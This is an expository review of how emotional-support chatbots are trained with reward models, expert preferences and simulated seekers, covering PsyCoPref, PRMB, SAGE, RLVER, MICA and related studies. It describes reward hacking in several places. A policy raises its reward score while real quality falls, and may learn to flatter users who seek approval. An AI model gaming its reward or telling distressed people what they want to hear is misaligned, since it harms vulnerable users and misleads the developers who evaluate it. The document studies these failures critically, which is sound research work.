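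That is good agreement, but on easy cases, because the dataset leaves out replies with similar scores. A policy in training often produces several similar replies, and the check does not show how well GPT-4o's scores would match therapists' choices among those.

The researchers then trained two reward models, with three and eight billion parameters, to minimise

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred reply wins. If that reply scores one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores much more strongly. This loss alone would allow all the scores to drift up or down together. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), a more recent emotional support system, uses the same kind of reward model with an extra term that prevents this drift.

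On the test pairs, both PsyCoPref reward models picked the labelled reply about 98% of the time, compared with 58% to 87% for three leading general-purpose reward models and 78% to 88% for four language models prompted to choose. But the labels came from GPT-4o, and the PsyCoPref models matched them more often than the therapists had. This suggests that the models learned GPT-4o's preferences along with whatever therapists would endorse. The comparison with therapists slightly favours the models, because the test pairs have the widest score gaps.

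Zhang and colleagues next trained policies in two ways. Ordinary DPO used the fixed pairs. In the iterative version, the current policy wrote eight replies to each client message, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o then compared the results with its own replies:

| Training of the eight-billion-parameter model | Wins against GPT-4o, any length | Wins with replies of similar length |
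|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Iterative DPO with the reward model | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Length explains part of the success, particularly for ordinary DPO, whose advantage over GPT-4o disappears when the replies are equally long. GPT-4o also judged the replies by the same principles it had used to label the training data. But the two therapists compared 200 pairs of replies themselves and also preferred the trained model overall. Their choices matched GPT-4o's 82.5% of the time. This is the best evidence that the training improved the replies in a way therapists value, although each comparison covered only one reply to one message. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a therapist review such replies before any client reads them.

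### When experts disagree

Agreement can be much worse when experts rate replies individually. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Although they shared a detailed rubric and practised together for 90 minutes, their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities, on a measure where 1 means all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between replies. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

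Much of the disagreement was a matter of principle. On one of the eight qualities, whether the chatbot made its limits clear, one psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging a 2 and a 4 produces a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

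Some of this disagreement would matter less in pairwise comparisons. A strict rater who takes half a point off every reply still ranks them in the same order, but the reliability measure counts the half point as disagreement. This and PsyCoPref's exclusion of close pairs probably explain much of the contrast with its 87% agreement. The dispute over limits would remain, because one psychiatrist would look for the explicit reminder and the other might prefer the reply without it.

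Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote or averaging. *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early alternative, d-PM (preference modelling with disagreement), which tries to estimate from a few experts' votes how acceptable a reply would be to people in general. Wang's doctoral thesis at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, *Emotionally Intelligent Conversational Agents* (2025), illustrates the aim with someone who barely sleeps and feels worthless. Advice to get enough sleep may please one seeker and infuriate another whose problem is that they can't. Telling the seeker that most people have felt this way at some point is less likely to divide opinion.

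The votes come from a dataset of about 17,000 replies. Between two and four experts labelled each reply with one of 15 codes based on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Wang counts four of these codes as unacceptable: advising without permission, confronting, giving orders and warning. The experts disagreed on whether a reply was acceptable in about 35% of cases.

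A majority vote turns three votes against one into the same label as four against none. Using the share of votes preserves the difference, but with so few experts, one unusual opinion can move the label by 25 to 50 percentage points. With d-PM, the share of votes is a starting point, which the method adjusts using what the preference model has learned from other replies. For reply i and verdict v (acceptable or unacceptable), the training target is

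target(v) = α × p(v) × q(v) / Q(v)

Here p is the share of experts who gave that verdict, q is the model's current estimate of its probability, and Q is the sum of those estimates over all the replies. The factor α makes the two targets add up to 1. Training moves q towards the target.

Suppose two of three experts accept a reply and the model's estimate is 90% acceptable. Across 100 replies, the estimates total 80 for acceptable and 20 for unacceptable.

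1. For acceptable, 0.667 × 0.9 / 80 = 0.0075.
2. For unacceptable, 0.333 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.0017.
3. Scaled to add up to 1, the target is 82% acceptable.

If the model's estimate had been 60%, the same two-to-one vote would have given a target of 43%. Dividing by Q counts against the more common verdict, so a reply needs more than average support to count as clearly acceptable. But the formula can't soften a unanimous vote, even if only two experts voted.

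To train a supporter with d-PM's estimates, Wang and colleagues had an existing chatbot write ten candidate replies and ranked them by estimated acceptability. They then trained the chatbot to make higher-ranked replies more likely, with a larger required gap in likelihood between replies further apart in the ranking. They also kept training it to imitate the human supporters in ESConv, so that it wouldn't lose the ability to write like them.

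Raters then judged 100 replies from each version of the strongest chatbot. They also estimated how many people would find each reply helpful, on a scale from 1 (nobody) to 5 (everybody).

| Treatment of the experts' votes | Overall quality (1–5) | Number of people helped (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.598 | 2.693 |
| Majority vote | 2.598 | 2.763 |
| Share of votes | 2.568 | 2.747 |
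| d-PM | 2.637 | 2.783 |

The gains are tiny, and the 0.04 difference in overall quality could easily be noise because the raters agreed only moderately (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance). Majority voting achieved most of the improvement in the estimated number of people helped. Wang argues that small gains are meaningful because raters avoid extreme scores, but even if they do, the gains could still be due to chance.

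Aiming for broad acceptability also has a drawback, because a reply that nobody objects to may be bland and may not suit the person receiving it. Where psychiatrists hold different principles about suicide or the role of AI, there may also be no general preference to estimate. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they rate anything, and keeping the ratings separate by approach. A crisis line could then train a model on the judgements of experts whose approach fits its work. They also suggest sending cases on which experts strongly disagree to a human instead of averaging the ratings.

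### Testing reward models on therapy cases

Developers need to know how often a reward model prefers the right reply. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this using 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which clients learn to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Each case has six sessions. Some cases come from textbooks and the American Psychological Association's website, and others from DiaCBT, a dataset of synthetic therapy conversations. At each of 13,893 points in these sessions, the reward model receives a summary of what has happened so far, the latest exchanges and the candidate replies.

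The good reply is whatever the counsellor wrote in the original case. For the bad ones, Zhou and colleagues instructed ten language models to build in subtle versions of 21 harms that therapy clients have reported. These fall into four groups:

- misconduct by the therapist, such as judging the client or not listening
- a poor relationship, such as distance or distrust
- a poor fit between client and treatment, such as unmet expectations
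- bad effects of treatment, such as worse problems or a loss of hope

Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. All three agreed on 84% of the pairs.

PRMB includes two kinds of test. In the pairwise test, the reward model compares the original reply with one harmful reply. In the best-of-N test, it has to put the original ahead of four harmful replies at once:

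pairwise accuracy = correct comparisons / all comparisons

best-of-N accuracy = cases in which the original beats all four / all cases

A reward model that ranks the original second out of five gets no credit for that case. The table shows five of the 16 models that Zhou and colleagues tested. The last column is a calculation of how often a model would rank the original above all four harmful replies if its pairwise accuracy applied to each comparison and its mistakes were independent.

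| Model | Pairwise | Best of five | Best of five if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (LLM judge) | 78.0% | 73.4% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini (LLM judge) | 83.7% | 62.7% | 49.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 60.9% | 49.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct (LLM judge) | 65.1% | 40.0% | 18.0% |

Much of the drop from pairwise to best-of-five accuracy comes from having four chances to make a mistake instead of one. Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that reward models struggle with several subtle distractors, but all five models did better than they would have if their mistakes were independent. For the reward models that score each reply separately, this is probably because one poor score for the original reply causes several losses at once. The LLM judges chose directly from the candidates,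 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp seems to have benefited from seeing them together.

The lower number is still more relevant to much of today's training, because iterative DPO takes the top reply out of eight and GRPO compares a whole group. In a third of PRMB's best-of-five cases, the top-ranked reward model scored a deliberately harmful reply highest, so a policy would have been trained to imitate it. The error rate in training should be lower, since a real policy would seldom write four harmful replies out of five, but a high pairwise score alone is weak evidence that a reward model will choose well from a group.

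Changes to the prompt did little to help the LLM judges. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step reduced its best-of-five accuracy from 62.7% to 57.8%, and showing it two examples reduced it to 60.0%. Supplying relevant CBT reference material instead raised accuracy to 65.8%.

The six leading models were worst at detecting slow, cumulative harms. In pairwise comparisons, they were right 86% of the time when the harm was misconduct by the therapist, but only 79% when it was a bad effect of treatment. Replies meant to cause worsening problems, a loss of hope or unpleasant feelings in therapy were among the most difficult in the best-of-five test. This fits the worry that reward models detect rudeness more easily than therapy that is making no progress. But a single reply can't show a loss of hope over several weeks, so the language models that wrote the replies had to invent a sentence that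 might contribute to it. Some of those sentences may not have been very harmful.

A more basic problem is that a reward model may be able to pick the better reply by recognising who wrote it. The original replies come from the source cases, while language models wrote all the harmful ones under special instructions. A reward model could score well by recognising the style of the cases without understanding therapy, or score badly because it had learned to favour the polished style of chatbots. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of very unusual length, which rules out one easy clue but leaves vocabulary and tone. The practitioners' check confirms that the original replies were usually better, but it does not show that the reward models preferred them for the right reasons. A fairer test would have the same language models write both the good and the harmful replies. PsyCoPref has less of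 this problem because language models wrote both replies in every pair.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a high PRMB ranking predicts better replies in use. They had four language models write 16 candidates for each prompt, let each reward model pick one, and scored the picks with BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of word meaning to compare a reply with a reference reply. The reward models' ranking on this test had a correlation of 0.70 with their PRMB ranking and 0.63 with their ranking on RewardBench 2, a general-purpose benchmark. The reported significance levels correspond to about nine reward models, so the difference could disappear if a few of them changed rank. The test is also partly circular, because PRMB rewards a preference for the original counsellor's reply and BERTScore rewards resemblance to a counsellor's reply. The two could therefore agree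 even if neither measured the quality of therapy. Practitioners' ratings of the selected replies would have been more informative.

### What happens when a policy trains against the reward model

Even a fair benchmark tests a reward model only on existing replies. Training produces new ones and favours those that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score this way without improving its replies. Zhang and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they trained a model on fixed pairs and its win rate against GPT-4o rose and then fell.

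Baldo and colleagues studied the problem using Sword Health's reward model, which agreed with held-out preferences 78.5% of the time. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a variant of GRPO and tracked its progress on MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy counsels simulated patients and an LLM judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

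The policy developed several verbal habits during the decline. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The policy also asked several questions at once, offered lists of options and explained the science behind exercises the client hadn't asked about. In one example, a client says that talks with an old friend are no longer the same because both have changed, and the trained policy writes two long paragraphs reinterpreting the client's situation before asking a question. Each habit may be harmless in a single reply. A psychologist comparing two replies might reasonably prefer the one that starts with a friendly "Okay", and a reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect that the policy now starts most of them that way.

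The researchers' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits among the high-scoring ones. It can add one new penalty at a time, and a smaller model then checks every reply against the current list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A reply that scores 1.2 but triggers two penalties ends up with 0.2, so it ranks below a plain reply that scores 0.8. The system drops a penalty from the list once no sampled reply triggers it. With this system, the policy's final MindEval score was 3.80 instead of 3.37. In the example of the changed friendship, its reply was a brief acknowledgement of the loss and a question about what the client missed most.

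Adding training data did not fix the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 extra pairs, each contrasting a reply that showed the bad habits with a good reply that avoided them, and retrained the reward model on the enlarged dataset. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a policy trained against it again gained reward while losing quality, mostly because it developed new bad habits. Training on several consecutive replies instead of one didn't prevent the problem either, even though the reward model's input then included the policy's earlier replies.

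The penalties rely on a language model to decide which of the psychologists' apparent preferences are mistakes, and it could be wrong. One penalty targets explanations of why a technique works, which some clients may find useful. Another targets long restatements of what the client has said, although restating is an ordinary counselling skill. Two further LLM judges also scored the penalised policy higher on MindEval, but they rated the same conversations with simulated patients.

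## Simulated users that report how they feel

Baldo and colleagues used simulated patients to test a trained chatbot. A simulated seeker can also supply the reward during training. One language model plays a person in distress, the chatbot being trained tries to comfort them, and the simulator reports how the character feels after every reply. A developer can run thousands of conversations this way without exposing anyone in real distress to a half-trained chatbot. But the feelings are invented, so the method works only if the simulator reacts to replies roughly as real seekers would.

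Developers already train chatbots on simulated users for other tasks. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders these users by complexity, from cooperative ones with a clear task to vague, emotional ones with their own personalities. The reward can be task completion when the user is cooperative, but training on a distressed user requires a reward that reflects a change in the user's mood.

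### How SAGE produces an emotion score

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, introduced SAGE, a simulated seeker that Tencent built to test chatbots' social skills. Each simulated seeker has four ingredients:

| Ingredient | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Persona | Name, age, occupation, habits, hobbies and way of speaking |
| Background | The event behind the distress, including its cause, its timeline, the conflicts and what the character has already tried |
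| Goal | What the character openly wants, here a heart-to-heart talk |
| Hidden intention | What the character really hopes to get but may not say outright |

A language model writes the personas and backgrounds. To keep the personas varied, it starts each one from three randomly chosen character traits, three sentences the person might say to friends, and an age. It also writes rules about which kinds of reply will lift or lower the character's mood.

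Each character has one of eight hidden intentions. Some characters want advice or an analysis of their problem. Others want someone to listen, to praise what they did, or to agree that they were not at fault. The policy has to infer the intention from hints.

After each of the policy's replies, the simulator goes through these steps:

1. It works out what the reply was trying to say and whether that fits the character's goal and hidden intention.
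2. It writes down the character's private thoughts and feelings about the reply.
3. It chooses a change in mood between −10 and +10 and adds it to the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100.
4. With the new score in its prompt, it decides on an attitude and a tone and writes the character's next message.

At 100, the character says thank you and goodbye. If the score gets very low, the character walks out.

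A simulated user might play a character whose colleague claimed credit for their work in a meeting, and who secretly wants praise for staying calm. The emotion score starts at 50. The policy offers five tips for talking to the manager, and the score drops to 45. The policy then says that staying calm in the meeting must have taken a lot of self-control, and the score rises to 53. If the character had the same story but wanted advice, the tips might have scored better than the compliment.

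### What the emotion score has been compared with

Zhang and colleagues found that, across ten chatbots, SAGE's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. The scores also had a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally connected the conversations were.

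However, all the ratings came from DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, rather than from people. The model played the seeker, wrote the character's private thoughts, and then rated how well those thoughts matched 12 statements from the questionnaire. The correlations therefore mainly show that DeepSeek-V3's outputs are consistent with each other. When it gives a low emotion score, it also writes unhappy thoughts and rates them as unhappy.

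In a smaller check, four human annotators reviewed 100 points in conversations, with all the information the simulator had about the character, and said whether the emotion score should go up or down. On average, they agreed with SAGE 85.3% of the time and with each other 78.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the simulator follows its script. But the annotators judged only the direction of the change, not its size, and they were predicting the feelings of a fictional character whose hidden intention they could read.

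The scores also depend on which language model plays the seeker. The average score across the tested chatbots was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o generously scored surface-level reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 marked down generic comfort. The ranking of the chatbots changed much less, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between the simulators. SAGE therefore seems more useful for comparing chatbots than for measuring how good each one is.

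### Training on the emotion score

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned SAGE from a test into a training environment. The name stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, and the reward is simple:

reward = final emotion score / 100

If the character ends the conversation with a score of 65, the whole conversation earns a reward of 0.65. The paper also mentions rewarding each turn with the current score, but it describes using only the final score in its experiments, which makes the feedback sparse.

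The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model without special training in emotional support. It practised on 500 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the seeker for at most ten turns (an appendix gives eight). The researchers trained some versions with PPO and others with GRPO, which used groups of four conversations.

Some versions of the policy had to think before each reply by writing a private plan of what to say and how to say it. Output that broke the required format received no reward.

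The test set, called the Sentient Benchmark, has 100 new scenarios with the same eight hidden intentions. A conversation succeeds if the score reaches 100 and fails if it ends below 10. The last column gives scores for casual chat, which the training did not include.

| Model | Emotional support score | Successes | Failures | Casual chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
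| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version nearly matched GPT-4o at emotional support but trailed it by 19 points in casual chat. If training had only made the model better at conversation in general, the casual chat gap should have been smaller, so some of the gain must be specific to the kind of scenario it was trained on. Its other abilities changed little; its score on a set of mathematics problems, for example, fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

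Thinking helped with both algorithms. According to Wang and colleagues, the versions without it tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you", while the versions with it responded more to the particular situation. An LLM judge rated the thinking version trained with PPO higher for empathy and insight, and the version without thinking higher for practical solutions.

The comparison between PPO and GRPO is less certain. On a sample of 30 test scenarios tracked during training, GRPO with thinking reached 83.8 and PPO with thinking reached 79.7.

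### Why a harsher simulator taught less

Training a supporter on difficult seekers seems natural, since one that can comfort them should manage the easy ones. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with a second, harsher simulator that never revealed its hidden intention and responded well only to replies that addressed it. The ordinary simulator could also respond well to general encouragement. Given the same replies, the ordinary simulator raised its score for 52.4% of them and the harsher one for 33.1%.

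They then trained policies with PPO against each simulator and tested them on both:

| Training | Score with the ordinary simulator | Score with the harsh simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulator, with thinking | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harsh simulator, with thinking | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary simulator, no thinking | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harsh simulator, no thinking | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The policies trained on harsh seekers did worse, even with harsh seekers. The researchers attribute this to weak policies having too little success to learn from. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a policy already shows sometimes, and a harsh simulator seldom rewards a weak policy's attempts.

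If each reply had an independent chance of raising the score, at the rates above, three successful replies in a row would happen in roughly 14% of attempts with the ordinary simulator and 4% with the harsh one. Consistent with this, the policy with thinking got worse at offering solutions under the harsh simulator, probably because most of its conversations never reached the point where advice would have been welcome.

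The harsh simulator was both stricter and more secretive, so the experiment can't show which change caused the harm. The model was also small and initially scored only 13.3. A stronger model might succeed often enough to learn from harsh seekers, and a weak one might too if training started with easy seekers and moved on to difficult ones.

### What "verifiable" means here

The "verifiable" in RLVER's name comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and returns the reward (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026). In mathematics and code, the check is exact, so two correct programs for checking a sum will always agree.

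Wang and colleagues call SAGE's emotion score deterministic because it follows from set reasoning steps and from the simulated character's persona, goals and conversation so far. But a language model carries out those steps, and using GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek-V3 for this raised SAGE's average score by 18 points. Even a model that always gave the same conversation the same score could be wrong every time. SAGE's human annotators disagreed with each other about a fifth of the time on whether a reply should make the character feel better or worse, so there is often no undisputed answer to check the score against. "Inspectable" would be more accurate than "deterministic", since a developer can read the generated thoughts behind each score.

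The main result has a related weakness. DeepSeek-V3 played the seeker in both training and testing, so a policy could have reached 79.2 either by becoming better at comforting people or by learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. The new test scenarios show that it did not just memorise its training conversations, but distinguishing these two explanations requires judges that had no part in the training.

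Wang and colleagues argue that their method resists reward hacking, for several reasons:

- The reward comes from explicit reasoning and not from an opaque reward model.
- The simulated seekers want different things, so no single trick pleases them all.
- The best policy did not win by writing more. Early in training, its replies were shorter than those of the version without thinking.
- The policy did not fall back on easy advice. Advice stayed rare, while praise and deeper empathy became more common and raised the emotion score more than before.

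The first argument is weak, because a policy can exploit a prompted language model just as it can exploit a trained reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this on medical and scientific questions. When GPT-4o-mini graded the replies during training, the scores it gave rose sharply, but the scores from a panel of reference judges improved much less and then levelled off. A more accurate grader reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

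The evidence on length rules out only one kind of reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues' policy learned to start most of its replies with "Okay", which barely lengthens them. More praise is also ambiguous, since it could be a sign of warmth or flattery.

Variety among the seekers is a better defence, but some of them want approval. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants to hear that they were not at fault, and in another 57 they want praise for what they did. The policy earns a high reward in these cases by agreeing and praising, whether or not the character deserves it. In 132 others, the character wants a critical analysis of the problem or help with self-reflection, so flattering everyone would fail. But Williams and colleagues found that a policy can learn to tell users apart and indulge only those who reward it. RLVER trains this skill of working out what each person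 wants to hear. Saying what they want to hear will often be good support, but the emotion score doesn't identify the cases where it isn't.

### Scoring a reply by what happens next

RLVER gives one reward to a whole conversation. Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated seekers to judge individual replies instead. Their method, RLFF-ESC, plays out what might follow each reply:

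1. It takes a conversation from a dataset, stops partway through and has the policy write several possible replies.
2. For each reply, a simulated seeker and the policy carry on talking. After each exchange, a third language model, the critic, scores how far the seeker's problem has been resolved.
3. The simulation ends when the critic's score passes a threshold or the conversation reaches a maximum length.
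4. The original reply then receives a reward based on the critic's last score and the number of turns it took:

reward = (critic's score + 1 / number of turns) / 2

Suppose one reply leads to a score of 0.8 after two turns and another leads to a score of 0.9 after five. The first gets (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65 and the second gets (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, so the faster reply wins even though the critic scored the slower one's result higher. This could be a drawback in emotional support, where exploring the problem before offering advice usually takes more turns.

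Simulating several futures for every reply throughout training would take a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues did it once to collect data. They labelled each reply good if its reward passed a threshold and bad otherwise, then trained a small reward model to predict the label. They used these predictions as the reward when training the policy with GRPO, and added a small reward for thinking before replying.

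In the test, GPT-4o played both the seeker and the critic. The table shows how often conversations based on ESConv resolved the seeker's problem within the turn limit, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, same prompt | 26.5% |
| DPO on the best and worst simulated replies | 31.5% |
| GRPO with a reward model that ranks replies | 26.9% |
| GRPO with an untrained reward model | 18.5% |
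| GRPO with the good-or-bad reward model (RLFF-ESC) | 41.5% |

The simulated futures seem to contain useful information, since even DPO gained from them. How the reward model used that information mattered at least as much. Training it to rank the replies barely helped, and an untrained reward model made the policy worse.

The strongest competing method, which improves the supporter's prompt with feedback from simulated conversations, reached 28.5% on ESConv. On ExTES, a dataset that ChatGPT wrote, RLFF-ESC beat this method by only about two points (32.5% against 30.3%).

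Three people with backgrounds in psychology also compared replies in 100 of the ESConv conversations and preferred RLFF-ESC to the strongest competitor 74% of the time. This is better evidence than a success rate judged by GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues present the method as a way to achieve lasting emotional improvement, but it simulates only the rest of one conversation. They acknowledge that they did not measure changes in real users' emotions.

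### How simulated seekers differ from real ones

The most common complaint about simulated seekers is that they are too easy to help. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts reviewed a simulated client meant for training human peer supporters. They found it overly agreeable, shallow and too grammatical. Trainees who practised with it had little chance to learn how to handle resistance or recover from a mistake.

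In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) transcribed 76 CBT sessions from public video sites and compared the emotional course of 58 of them with that of synthetic sessions on similar problems. They used a word list with emotional ratings to track how positive, intense and in control each speaker sounded. The synthetic counsellors resembled real ones fairly closely, but the synthetic clients differed more from real clients. In particular, they returned to their usual mood faster after becoming more positive or negative. If the simulated seekers used in training also recover too easily, training will reward the policy for comfort that would not have worked on a person.

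The study also reports that the emotional paths of real and synthetic clients had almost no correlation (0.01 for how positive they sounded). This is weak evidence about realism, because two real clients were no more alike (0.02). The correlation of 0.22 between pairs of synthetic clients is more informative, because it suggests that they follow a common pattern that real clients lack. The real sessions may not be typical either, since most clients would not want their therapy on a public website. A word list can also miss the meaning of a sentence.

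Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, tried to build a more realistic simulated seeker. They collected 11,066 support conversations from Reddit, keeping the swearing and very short messages that other datasets often filter out, and trained Llama-3-8B on 8,868 of them. Each simulated seeker follows a profile of nine features, including how much they resist help, how much they reveal and how long their messages are. The profile also sets the mix of four small add-on modules, which came to specialise in different kinds of seeker during training, such as open and cooperative people or withdrawn ones.

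Prompting a general-purpose model with the same profile worked less well. On a scale where 1 means the seeker's behaviour matched the profile perfectly, GPT-5 scored 0.32, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.43 and the trained simulator scored 0.55. Prompted models did especially poorly on psychological features, scoring only around 0.2 on traits such as resistance. This matters for SAGE, which also relies on prompts to make its characters anxious or suspicious, although Heo and colleagues did not test SAGE. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared the new simulator with three earlier ones and preferred it in about 70% of comparisons.

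Chatbots that had done well with cooperative simulated seekers did worse with the new simulator's seekers, and their ranking changed. The chatbots kept apologising when seekers resisted help and kept asking questions when seekers said little. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the conversations and found a larger decline than the LLM judge did on most skills. On a five-point scale, they scored the chatbots' suggestions 1.6 points lower with the new simulator than with ESC-Judge, an earlier simulator that relies on a prompted GPT-4o. Reddit users writing to strangers may behave differently from people confiding in a chatbot, so the new simulator could also be inaccurate.

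Heo and colleagues built their simulator for testing, but developers could also train a policy with it. RLVER's results suggest that a small model might learn very little from the most resistant seekers. Developers could use the profiles to start with open, talkative seekers and add resistant ones as the policy improves.

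## Assigning credit to single turns and reasoning steps

When each conversation gets one final score, as in RLVER, a group of four ten-turn conversations gives GRPO only four scores for forty replies.

Suppose each of the ten replies in a conversation raises or lowers the final score by about one point, independently of the others. When the final score is used to estimate one reply's effect, the other nine add about three points of noise (the square root of nine), three times the effect itself. Averaging over about nine conversations would reduce this noise to the size of the effect, and a reliable estimate would take many more.

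Scoring every reply separately requires a fair basis for comparing the scores. At the first turn, the four replies in a group all answer the same message, so comparing them is fair. By turn five, one seeker may have explained how they lost their job and begun to calm down, while another may have received advice too early and become irritated. An ordinary reply to the first seeker could easily score higher than a skilful apology to the second.

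A developer could compare replies fairly by sampling four at every turn of every branch, but that would produce 1,024 branches by the fifth turn and over a million by the tenth. Some methods for training agents group moments when different attempts reach the same state. This suits an agent that keeps returning to the same web page, but two conversations about someone's distress rarely reach the same point. A third option is to use PPO's value function. Its errors can build up over a long conversation, though RLVER trained its best policy with PPO.

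### EMPA: a seeker's needs as a point in space

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, created a test environment that scores replies as the conversation goes along. One language model plays the seeker and another, the judge, keeps track of what the seeker still needs. A third, the director, can release more of the seeker's memories, change the pace or end the conversation. The judge records the unmet needs as three coordinates:

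| Need | A reply earns 1 point if it | A reply earns 3 points if it | A reply loses the most if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (being understood) | Grasps what the seeker means | Offers a new way to see the problem | Badly misreads the seeker or denies their experience (−4) |
| Affective (having feelings accepted) | Acknowledges feelings the seeker has expressed | Recognises a deeper feeling they haven't expressed | Blames them for their feelings or keeps repeating a formula (−5) |
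| Proactive (feeling able to act) | Affirms what they have done or gives concrete advice | Removes a barrier such as perfectionism | Denies the worth of their goals (−5) |

Milder faults, such as lecturing or hollow sympathy, cost 2 points. A reply can earn and lose points on the same need.

The starting point comes from the judge's ratings of nine features of the seeker's situation. These include how deeply the seeker hides their emotions and which kind of support matters most to them. The largest possible needs are 21, 27 and 27, and the 30 test scenarios start at an average distance of about 32 from the origin, where every need is met. (EMPA stores needs as negative numbers that good replies raise towards zero. The examples below leave out the minus signs.)

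One of the characters, Lin Xiaoyue, has quit her job to prepare for a graduate entrance exam, and her practice scores have stopped improving. She already has a study plan, so her cognitive need is low. Above all, she wants someone to recognise why she took the risk. Slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her. Study tips would help her much less than a reply that showed understanding of her determination.

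Zhang and colleagues tested whether EMPA's scores depend on the seeker's needs. They took 251 replies with positive scores and reversed some of the seeker's priorities without changing the reply. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, by 1.22 points on average, although the median fall was only 0.17. Some of these falls would probably have happened even without the reversal, because the researchers chose replies with positive scores, and an inconsistent judge would tend to rate those lower the second time.

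Another test replaced 98 replies with gushing sympathy, motivational slogans or psychological jargon, and the score fell in 81.6% of cases. A simple weighted sum of the judge's ratings fell in 85.9%, so the ability to detect empty replies probably comes mostly from the written criteria. The coordinates were more useful in the first test, where the simple sum fell in only 46.2% of cases.

Human ratings could not show whether the scores are accurate. In a pilot study, annotators read a character's description and tried to judge each reply as that person would, but they disagreed substantially and struggled to imagine unfamiliar lives. The researchers therefore did not use these ratings as a standard for EMPA, so it remains unclear whether real people feel better as the distance falls.

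### The fall in distance as a reward

MICA, short for multi-granularity intertemporal credit assignment, turns EMPA into a training environment. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, reward each reply for how much closer it brings the seeker to the origin:

distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

Suppose a seeker's cognitive, affective and proactive needs are 3, 4 and 0, which puts them at a distance of 5.

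1. A good reply acknowledges the seeker's feelings and moves the point to (3, 2, 0). The new distance is 3.61, so the reply earns 5 − 3.61 = 1.39.
2. A poor reply then makes the seeker feel judged and moves the point to (3, 3, 0). The distance rises to 4.24, so the reply earns −0.64.

The two rewards add up to 0.76 (allowing for rounding), the total fall from 5 to 4.24. This is the same total that a single reward at the end would give, but the good reply now gets credit and the poor one gets blame.

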